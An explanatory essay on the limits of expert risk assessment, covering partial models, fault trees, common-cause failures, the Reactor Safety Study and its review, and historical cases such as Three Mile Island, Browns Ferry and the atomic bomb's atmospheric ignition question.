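# Why experts are fallible in assessing risk: partial models, extrapolation from related cases, and the limits of expert knowledge

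## What a risk assessment contains and what experts supply

A risk assessment estimates what harm could happen, how likely it is and how large it would be. Governments ask for one before they license a reactor or approve a pesticide, and companies make their own before they put a new vehicle on the road. Most assessors are specialists such as engineers, toxicologists, geologists and epidemiologists. They can rarely measure the risk of a complex system directly, so they split it into parts they know something about and combine these into an overall estimate.

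Experts know more about some parts of a risk assessment than others. For some parts they have hard facts, which are well-established measurements or results that bear directly on that part, such as how often a common type of valve sticks. For others they have a model that somebody has tested against real-world results. Where they have neither, a specialist has to estimate. An estimate of something that available data and tested models do not settle is usually called expert judgment. Much expert judgment is extrapolation, which means using knowledge of one case (the source case) to estimate something in another (the target case). Engineers extrapolate when they use a valve's behavior at ordinary temperatures to estimate its behavior at much higher ones. A partial model is trustworthy for some parts of a problem but does not cover the others or has not been tested on them. Models of new technologies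 are nearly always partial.

Three psychologists, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, began studying how people, including experts, judge such risks in the 1970s. They founded a research institute for this work, Decision Research, in 1976, according to the Alliance for Decision Education, a non-profit organization. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviewed work on experts in the laboratory and in the field. In Scientific American's *When Assessing Novel Risks, Facts Are Not Enough* (2019), Fischhoff recalls that leaders in nuclear power and genetic engineering called early on, wanting help with a public that disliked them. He and his colleagues studied how people assess risks and put the same questions to technical experts. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) argued that formal analyses of new hazards look objective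 but still contain a large share of judgment, because someone has to decide how to structure the problem, which consequences to consider and how much each branch of the analysis matters. If they are right, an important question about any assessment is where expert knowledge ends between the facts and the final estimate.

### The self-driving car, in parts

Fischhoff's example in the Scientific American article is a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. An analyst might divide the risk into the probabilities that the car's laser sensors detect the pedestrian, that the pedestrian acts predictably, and that a human driver takes control at the moment when the pedestrian is unseen or unpredictable. Physicists understand pulsed-laser sensors well, but when Fischhoff wrote, it was much less clear how the sensors perform in snow and gloom. Research on how pedestrians behave around such cars barely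 existed. Studies of drivers did exist, and they predicted that people cannot stay vigilant enough to handle rare emergencies.

A rough formula shows how this unevenness affects the answer. Let *u* be the probability, in one encounter, that the sensors miss the pedestrian, *p* the probability that the pedestrian does something the car does not predict, and *d* the probability that the driver then fails to intervene. When *u* and *p* are small, the chance of a collision is about (*u* + *p*) × *d*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers have measured *u* in clear weather and are sure it is close to 1 in 100,000. Nobody has measured *p*, which might lie anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and *d* might be 0.3 or 0.9. The result ranges from about 6 collisions per million encounters to about 900, a factor of 150. A better understanding of sensor physics would hardly narrow that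 range.

Since 2019, data has replaced judgment for some of these parts. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so a model of its cars no longer needs to include a driver who might step in. The company counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, and estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas. These are Waymo's own figures, but it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the crash reports are public. The risk its cars pose to pedestrians on those streets is now close to a hard fact, and measuring it did not require a theory of pedestrian behavior.

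The comparison doesn't cover all driving conditions, though. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo notes that neither side includes appreciable snow. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall, and the company uses closed-course tests and simulation to fill the gap. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state barred the cars from freeways effective November 11, 2026, after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Three of them entered one closure on Highway 101. Waymo fairly points out that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Still, anyone who had used the surface-street figures to judge freeway safety would have been extrapolating, even with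 an unusually good source case.

### Where judgment enters a model

Fischhoff's *Risk* (1989), a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council, gives the fullest account of what experts add to the facts. He considers the need for judgment a defining characteristic of risk assessment, because the policy questions that depend on it typically demand more scope and precision than the hard knowledge of any discipline can provide. He finds five kinds of judgment in risk models, both for sudden accidents and for slow poisons.

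Someone has to choose which elements of the system to include in a risk assessment. For a nuclear plant, these may be valves, controls and piping; for a waste site, they may be the rock, the rainfall and the construction next door. Real hazards, unlike school physics exercises, don't come with all the necessary facts and no others. Fischhoff (2025), in *Bounded disciplines and unbounded problems*, returns to this contrast between the bounded problems on which scientists hone their skills and the unbounded ones people face. Someone also has to choose which harms to count. When Fischhoff and his colleagues asked about nuclear power, experts and laypeople agreed that it kills few people in a typical year, but the public gave more weight to what could happen in a very bad year.

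The analyst must then link the elements. Not every element affects every other, and a model that linked them all would be unusable, so the analyst decides which malfunctions in one system matter to the performance of another and leaves out the other connections.

The assessment then needs numbers, which in Fischhoff's examples range from the number of chemical workers, available from a census, to the rate of sabotage ten years from now at a plant that has not been built. Even the firmer numbers require some interpretation. Waymo compares its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with a human rate of 3.77, which includes a correction for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, are never reported to the police. The company acknowledges that this share may differ from city to city. Recalculating without the correction gives a human rate of about 2.6, still almost four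 times Waymo's, which shows that this judgment makes little difference to the conclusion.

Someone must also judge the quality of the assessment as a whole, and the standard depends on its use. An estimate that is good enough for deciding whether to fund more research may be far too loose for deciding whether to license a plant. Last, someone chooses how to obtain the experts' judgments. Listing every mistake that a plant's operators might make requires remembering past errors. Estimating how often each mistake will happen requires pooling many experiences and projecting them forward, a different mental task that may suit a different expert. The right expert need not be a scientist. Fischhoff mentions workers, who know how people really use their respirators.

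He notes that even the most accomplished scientists are laypeople on any aspect of a risk outside their training. A toxicologist who has fed a chemical to rats still needs someone else's knowledge of how people come into contact with it, and may not notice how much the final figure depends on that knowledge. He also notes that few experts would claim to know all the answers, yet detailed accounts of their judgments are rare. Some analysts leave them out because they think everyone knows that judgment is involved, some because they doubt that anything beyond thinking hard can improve it, and others because their employers or hearings officials want statements of fact and reward the omission. This matters because conjectures, even good ones, are more likely than published and replicated results to be overturned, and a reader who cannot tell the two apart will trust them equally.

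### Rare disasters and aging records

The events that people most want estimated have the sparsest records, partly because great floods and plagues are fortunately infrequent, and partly because societies seldom go ahead with projects that might often kill large numbers of people. Fischhoff observes that the difficult cases are those in which everyone knows that the probability of disaster is low, but not how low it is.

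In his nuclear example, he cites a 1979 figure of 500 to 1,000 reactor-years of operation without a full-scale meltdown (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the true rate is 1 meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of no meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years is about 90 percent. If the true rate is ten times higher, the chance is still about 37 percent. A record of that length without a meltdown is therefore weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one. Ruling out any rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

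Waiting does not entirely solve the problem, because the technology changes in the meantime. Designers alter the reactor, operators retrain, and regulators write new rules, so the next 1,000 reactor-years may differ appreciably from the last. Fischhoff points out that any attempt to learn from experience and make a technology safer also makes that experience less relevant to the technology's future performance. The old record probably often overstates the risk after such changes, but a change can also introduce a new danger. He notes that deep artificial reservoirs may make earthquakes more likely in some areas, in which case the seismic record from before the dam understates the risk.

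### Chance and ignorance

An estimate can be uncertain because the outcome depends on chance or because the estimator lacks knowledge. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knew that reactors melt down once in 10,000 reactor-years still couldn't say which plant would melt down or in what year, because that depends on chance, and further study wouldn't change this. If they didn't know whether the rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, evidence could help them find out.

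A single probability can hide uncertainty about the underlying rate. One hundred reactors running for 30 years accumulate 3,000 reactor-years. The expected number of meltdowns is 0.3 if the rate is one per 10,000 reactor-years, and 3 if it is one per 1,000. Analysts who think the two rates equally likely may report the average, which implies 1.65 meltdowns. But the fleet's true rate is one or the other. If the analysts have leaned toward the wrong one, they are wrong about all 100 reactors at once, and that error does not even out across plants as bad luck at individual plants tends to.

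### Trans-science

Some gaps in knowledge cannot practically be filled. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. His best-known example starts from high-dose experiments showing that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit then in force for the public, should raise the rate by half a percent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent.

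Regulators extrapolate from high doses, and their estimate depends on the curve they choose. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the response to X-rays at low doses is quadratic, growing with the square of the dose. A purely quadratic curve with the same doubling point, 30 roentgens, would put the increase at 0.0025 percent, two hundred times smaller than the linear estimate.

Reactor accidents were another of his examples. Engineers had calculated probabilities as low as 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, and observing such a rate would require running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. He distinguished this from related questions that science can settle. No expert disputes that catastrophe would follow if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped and there were no further safeguards. Whether all the rods could ever fail together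 is trans-scientific, and well-qualified experts disagree about it. He thought ordinary engineering also raises trans-scientific questions when a structure is too large for a full-scale trial. Engineers don't build a test copy of the Aswan Dam to see how it ages, so they extrapolate and add strength to allow for the uncertainty.

Weinberg stretched the term rather far by also applying it to the behavior of particular individuals, which he thought too variable to predict, and to questions of value, such as which research deserves money. A letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, sent to *Minerva*, the journal that had published him, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with ones it cannot answer yet. The objection is a good one, as self-driving cars show. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, that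 demonstrating such cars' reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far. Ten years later Waymo's mileage has reached the bottom of that range, and whether the cars are reliable on injuries has largely become an ordinary scientific question, at least for surface streets without snow. However, Kalra and Paddock were asking about proof before release, and most of the evidence came from cars already carrying passengers.

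Weinberg thought scientists' main duty to the public in such cases was to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins. He found them reluctant to do so. In the bitter dispute of his day over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable. He also thought the duty was not easy even for willing scientists, because experts often disagree about how far their own expertise extends.

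## Risk models that leave out some of the ways to fail

Nobody can watch reactors long enough to observe an accident rate of 1 in 10 million per year, so engineers calculate the rate instead. Their main tool is the fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system failure into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works backward, asking at each step what could cause the event above, until the branches end in failures common enough to count. The arithmetic is simple and correct given its inputs, but much of the error in the result comes from causes of failure that the analyst left out of the tree.

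### The arithmetic of a fault tree

A fault tree connects events through two kinds of junction, called gates. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it do. If those events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. For two independent events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one is *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is very close to the plain sum when both are small. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of two open valves on parallel pipes. Both must fail shut to stop the flow, so an AND gate connects their failures. If the valves were one after the other on a single pipe, either failure would stop the flow, so the gate would be an OR gate.

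Analysts reduce a large fault tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of component failures that bring the system down. In an example from the University of Nottingham's slides *Fault Tree Analysis*, a system of four components fails if B and D both fail, or if A, B and C all fail. Suppose each component fails independently once in 100 demands. B and D then both fail once in 10,000 demands, and A, B and C all fail once in a million, so the pair accounts for about 99 percent of the risk. An engineer with money to improve one component should probably spend it on B, which appears in both combinations.

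All this multiplying assumes independence. Take a plant with two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and let each fail once in 100 demands. The plant loses cooling only if both fail, which independent pumps would do once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that once in 1,000 demands a single cause disables both. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of reactor risk assessment, mentions two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both of them incorrectly. The shared cause needs a branch of its own, joined to the rest by an OR gate, and the total becomes 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. That is eleven times the original answer. (If the shared cause is already part of each pump's 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 925, which hardly differs.)

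Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Because of it, adding backups of the same kind can lower the calculated risk far more than the actual risk. With a third pump, the calculated chance of losing all three is 1 in a million if failures are assumed to be independent. If the shared cause disables the third pump too, the actual chance stays at about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than calculated.

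Common causes are also harder to learn about from experience, because a cause that triggers all the failures at once gives much less warning than independent failures do. Lewis and colleagues point out that when an accident needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the separate events happen often enough for people to study them. Over 10,000 trials, the chance of the accident is only 1 percent, but each event will have happened about 100 times.

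Some failures don't fit neatly into a tree of yes-or-no branches. A valve can leak instead of being open or shut. A fire can be small or large, and crews may put it out early or late. Lewis and colleagues thought that analysts could extend the method to such cases, but that the tree modeled them only imperfectly.

### Missing branches and the people who read the tree

An incomplete fault tree would do less harm if readers allowed for what was missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether they do, using the example of a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees that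 lacked three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

Students who noticed that causes were missing should have assigned them to "all other problems." With the full tree, students put 7.8 percent of failures in that category. When the tree omitted the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the figure should have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14.0 percent. Students assigned most of the missing share to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still on the tree. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople.

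| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

That description is slightly unfair to the mechanics. Given the same pruned tree, they made about 41 percent of the necessary adjustment, while the students made about 16 percent. Experience seems to have helped, although the comparison is rough because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. The mechanics still failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

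Both groups may have reasonably inferred that the tree listed the main causes and left out only minor ones, because the instructions called the named branches "major deficiencies." This may well explain part of the result. But a regulator reading a reactor study is in the same position, and will make the same mistake if the analysts have missed something large. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall, which an inference about the branches' relative size can't explain. Splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, too.

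### What analysts tend to leave out

Real assessments have similar gaps, and Slovic and colleagues list six that recur, with an example of each. Three concern what scientists and designers knew. DDT came into wide use before scientists had considered the side effects that later made it look like a mixed blessing. Effects that build up slowly escape notice for longer than sudden ones. Everyone knew that coal mining killed miners, but researchers were slow to discover what acid rain from coal-burning plants did to ecosystems. Designers may also understand each part of a machine without seeing how the parts affect one another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

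Safety measures also change how people behave. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people feel protected and build on the flood plain. When a flood does come, it destroys so much more that average yearly losses end up higher than before. An engineer who correctly calculated how often the river would overtop the levee could still underestimate the damage by leaving out the new building.

Human error is on the list because of Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted on March 28, 1979. In Bartel's account, the pumps of the secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. A relief valve correctly opened to release the rising pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps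 that the reactor needed. It is much harder to list in advance the mistaken beliefs that a badly designed control room might give its operators than to include a stuck valve in a fault tree.

The last item is common-cause failure, as in the fire of March 22, 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Cables for separate safety systems ran close together, violating the plant's own separation requirements. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Slovic and colleagues report that it damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. At the worst point, five and a half hours in, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and their only source of fresh water was a pump meant for another purpose and too small for long-term use. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. Human error had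 started the fire, but Lewis and colleagues credit human improvisation with saving the reactor. Analysts find improvisation just as hard to include in a fault tree as error, and leaving it out makes a plant look more dangerous than it is.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant broke out while a government team was finishing the most ambitious fault-tree analysis yet attempted. American authorities had wanted a figure for the probability of a serious reactor accident for years. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that a 1957 estimate put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and called the probability exceedingly low, around 1 in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that "no one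 knows now or will ever know" its exact size. Some of the experts refused to give a figure because doing so would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be estimated.

According to Bartel, a contractor in the 1960s calculated the probability of a major reactor accident as somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission did not believe the result, attributed much of the error to common-cause accidents, and left the study unpublished. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of the agency, asked to see it. The commission refused and promised a better study.

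Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the new work with Saul Levine of the commission and a team of more than 50. They analyzed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They used fault trees to estimate failure rates for individual systems, and event trees, which run forward in time from an initial mishap, to find which combinations of failures would melt the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the old agency, published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and thought this accurate to within a factor of 5.

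Officials presented the findings with more confidence than that. Dixy Lee Ray, the last head of the old commission, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are far more certain. Anyone can calculate them exactly from the contents of the deck, whereas Rasmussen's team could not be sure it had identified every way a reactor could fail.

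### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven specialists to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Some were critics of the study, some were defenders and some were neither. They reported in 1978 that the study was a conscientious and honest effort and that its method was sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but were certain that its error bands were too narrow. They could not say how wide the bands should be, only that a factor of 5 was too small. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with the host that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

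Some of the errors they found made the risk estimate too high, while others suggested it was too low. The team had given operators too little credit for coping with the unexpected and had often used cautious values from regulators, both of which raised the estimate. But it had also dealt poorly with common causes of failure and may have left out some ways the reactor could fail, which suggested that the true risk was higher. There was little data for many components, and engineers had to extrapolate from equipment in ordinary service to the extreme conditions of a reactor accident.

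Lewis and colleagues noticed that Rasmussen's team searched for common causes only after setting aside the accident paths that looked very unlikely. The team narrowed the search this way because a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first mishap to a final outcome. But a common cause can make a seemingly unlikely path likely. If a sequence needs four independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is 1 in 100 million, and an analyst would reasonably drop it. But if a fire could produce all four failures once in 100,000 demands, the risk would be a thousand times larger than the analyst calculated. The reviewers were unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added only negligibly to the total risk.

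The study did include a separate calculation for Browns Ferry, which put the chance of a core melt, once the fire had started, at 1 in 300. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because all four ran on compressed air from the same tank, which had run out. As part of the calculation, the analysts treated the time of failure as random and found a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the danger was greater. Lewis and colleagues remark that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of gas would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

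The panel members disagreed about how much the study might have missed. Some thought that unidentified accident sequences could multiply the total by a small factor at most, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had brought no serious surprise, except possibly Browns Ferry. Others had a nagging feeling that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that using the method on so complex a system could justify high confidence that the risk was well below the level operating experience had already ruled out.

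On January 18, 1979, ten weeks before the core melted at Three Mile Island, the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method and allowed its staff to compare designs and accident sequences.

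### Predicted and observed core damage

Defenders of the study thought the reviewers were too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study's predictions with operating experience and argued that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry-side reply by Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the core-melt estimate could be too low by a factor of 4 at most and was most likely too high by a factor of 12. It also agreed with the reviewers' main point, concluding that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

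The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies about one so far. There have been five at large power plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If core melts were independent and the predicted rate were correct, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 percent.

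The melts were not independent, however, because one earthquake and the tsunami that followed it caused all three at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead of reactors, there were three where the prediction was one. The chance of three or more would be about 8 percent if the estimate were right. So the record comes close to refuting the estimate if each reactor counts separately, but is only weak evidence against it if melts with a common cause count as one. The highest rate in the study's stated range, 1 in 4,000, would imply exactly five melts.

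The comparison is also unfair to Rasmussen's team in some respects. They studied two American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that did not closely resemble either. American reactors have run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, compared with the quarter of one expected from the estimate. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least one melt would be about 22 percent, so the American record is compatible with it. However, these counts leave out several smaller accidents that melted fuel at early reactors. Plants also changed after each disaster, so a single rate for the whole period is somewhat artificial.

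The estimate was therefore probably too low, by a factor of perhaps three to five, for the world's reactors as people built and ran them, though it may have been about right for American ones. That is a respectable result for a number that many specialists had thought unknowable. The defenders' suggestion that the estimate was twelve times too high looks less accurate, because it would imply well under one accident worldwide so far.

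### Finding weak points without trusting the total

The best defense of fault trees is that they are useful even without a reliable estimate of overall risk. Fischhoff notes that designers of complex technologies commonly use them to organize their thinking and coordinate their work, and only sometimes to estimate overall risk, usually quite imprecisely. While building the trees, Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor was a problem with a check valve, which lets fluid through in one direction only. By the time Lewis and colleagues wrote, engineers had dealt with the problem in the reactors concerned, without needing to know whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

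The study's ranking of accidents was valuable too. Safety work before 1975 had concentrated on sudden ruptures of large pipes. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, ordinary operating disturbances and human errors mattered more than people had thought. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC had not adjusted its research and rules to match. The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. The study had not identified the exact sequence, in which operators turned off pumps they needed, and had analyzed a different manufacturer's reactor. But a regulator who had acted on its ranking would have focused more on small leaks and human error.

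Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, went further in a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes, saying that forty years on, the study had missed no important accident sequences. This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), an assessment of five plants. It reports that experience had revealed failures less well recognized in 1975, including leaking seals on the reactor coolant pumps, dependencies between systems and further common-cause mechanisms. Experience had also revealed new ways for operators to recover.

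How well the defense works depends on the conclusion being drawn. A weak point that an analyst finds is real even if the tree leaves out others, and fixing it makes the plant safer. Rankings are less reliable. An error that changes every estimate by the same factor leaves the order intact, but omissions rarely affect every estimate equally. Suppose an analyst compares the joint failure of the two cooling pumps with a pipe break that happens once in 2,000 demands. If the pumps fail independently, their joint failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and ranks below the pipe break. Adding the shared cause to the tree raises that probability to about 1 in 900, which ranks above it. The Reactor Safety Study did not find fires to be important, so an engineer who relied on its ranking alone would have had little reason to worry about how the cables ran. The defense gives the least support to the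 conclusion that nothing else matters much, which a regulator needs before calling a plant safe enough.

Abandoning quantitative risk analysis also has drawbacks. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more of this analysis. NASA relied on qualitative methods instead, and began to return to quantitative ones only after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. An alarming estimate may be useful even if it is imprecise, because it prompts people to look for the reason.

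In its 1990 assessment, the NRC advised caution about any calculated rate of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of the uncertainties that remained in the method. Below some level like this, the calculated risk is likely to be smaller than the risk from the failures the model leaves out, even if the model is right about the ones it includes.

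## The chance that a trusted safety argument is wrong

The NRC's caution about very small calculated risks applies to any safety argument, not only to fault trees. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this general point, with a focus on disasters that have enormous stakes and tiny estimated probabilities. Suppose a careful study puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the study's argument is sound, so a reader who wants to know the overall chance has to allow for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

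### Splitting the probability in two

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given." P(X|A) is the figure in the study. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A) the chance that it contains a serious flaw. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It is usually small too, because a bad argument for safety doesn't make anything dangerous.

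Suppose a study puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in ten million. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total would barely change if the stated risk were one in a trillion, or even zero.

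The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If the stated risk were 10 percent, the same two guesses would change the estimate by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity. She also needs a model, which includes the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies and a decision about which other planets to ignore. Then she has to do the calculation. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate and the calculation is correct, so

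P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

"Adequate" is weaker than "true." Newton's mechanics is not exactly right, but it is good enough for many purposes.

"Probing the Improbable" gives Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as an example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated the age from the planet's heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more of it. The paper's example of a failed calculation is the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Separating these kinds of failure is useful because they need different remedies. A second person who repeats the arithmetic may catch a mistake in units, but will reproduce any mistake in the model.

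To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues look at error rates in published science and in hospitals. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 articles in a large biomedical database. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004) found flaws in about 11 percent of the statistical results they sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and transcription. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose 1 to 2 percent of the times they administer a drug. Ord and colleagues conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not an unreasonable estimate.

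These figures are rough substitutes for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. A rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion, error rates in biomedical papers may not apply to physics, and a prominent safety review gets more scrutiny than an average article. On the other hand, journals fail to retract many papers that are wrong. The figures make it very hard to believe that any long argument has only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, but they don't establish the chance for a particular argument. They are also easy to misquote. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, turns 11 percent of results into one in ten articles, which is a different quantity because one article can contain many results.

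### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If this fusion released enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on radiation. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

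The best-known analysis dates from 1946, a year after that test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast fusion would produce energy at each temperature with how fast the hot air would lose it. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which emit X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. A fire can spread only if production exceeds loss. They did not know the rate of fusion, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei, which probably made the estimate too high. Even so, losses exceeded production at every temperature.

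They called the ratio of losses to production the safety factor, and it shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their finding that it fell to "only about 1.6" just beyond a temperature that corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. The actual margin was wider, because the inputs exaggerated the danger and bombs could not heat the air that much. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the heated air at a few million degrees. In the 1950s Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who were not told directly why anyone wanted the data, measured the fusion of nitrogen and found it less likely than the 1946 analysis had assumed.

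Pessimistic inputs protect against a wrong number, but they don't help if the model lacks a process that matters. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew this. They considered hydrogen from steam as well as nitrogen, and conceded that some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they thought further work highly desirable. One reaction they did not consider, unrelated to ignition, later affected the whole atmosphere. Neutrons from bomb tests turned atmospheric nitrogen into radiocarbon, and its relative concentration in the air doubled in the 1960s.

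According to a popular story, Compton agreed to proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck and reports that Bethe dismissed it as nonsense. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He was right that the air could not ignite. But a probability of ignition in 1945 would have described the physicists' knowledge. Even someone who has proved from known physics that something is impossible can still ask how likely the proof is to be wrong.

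### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

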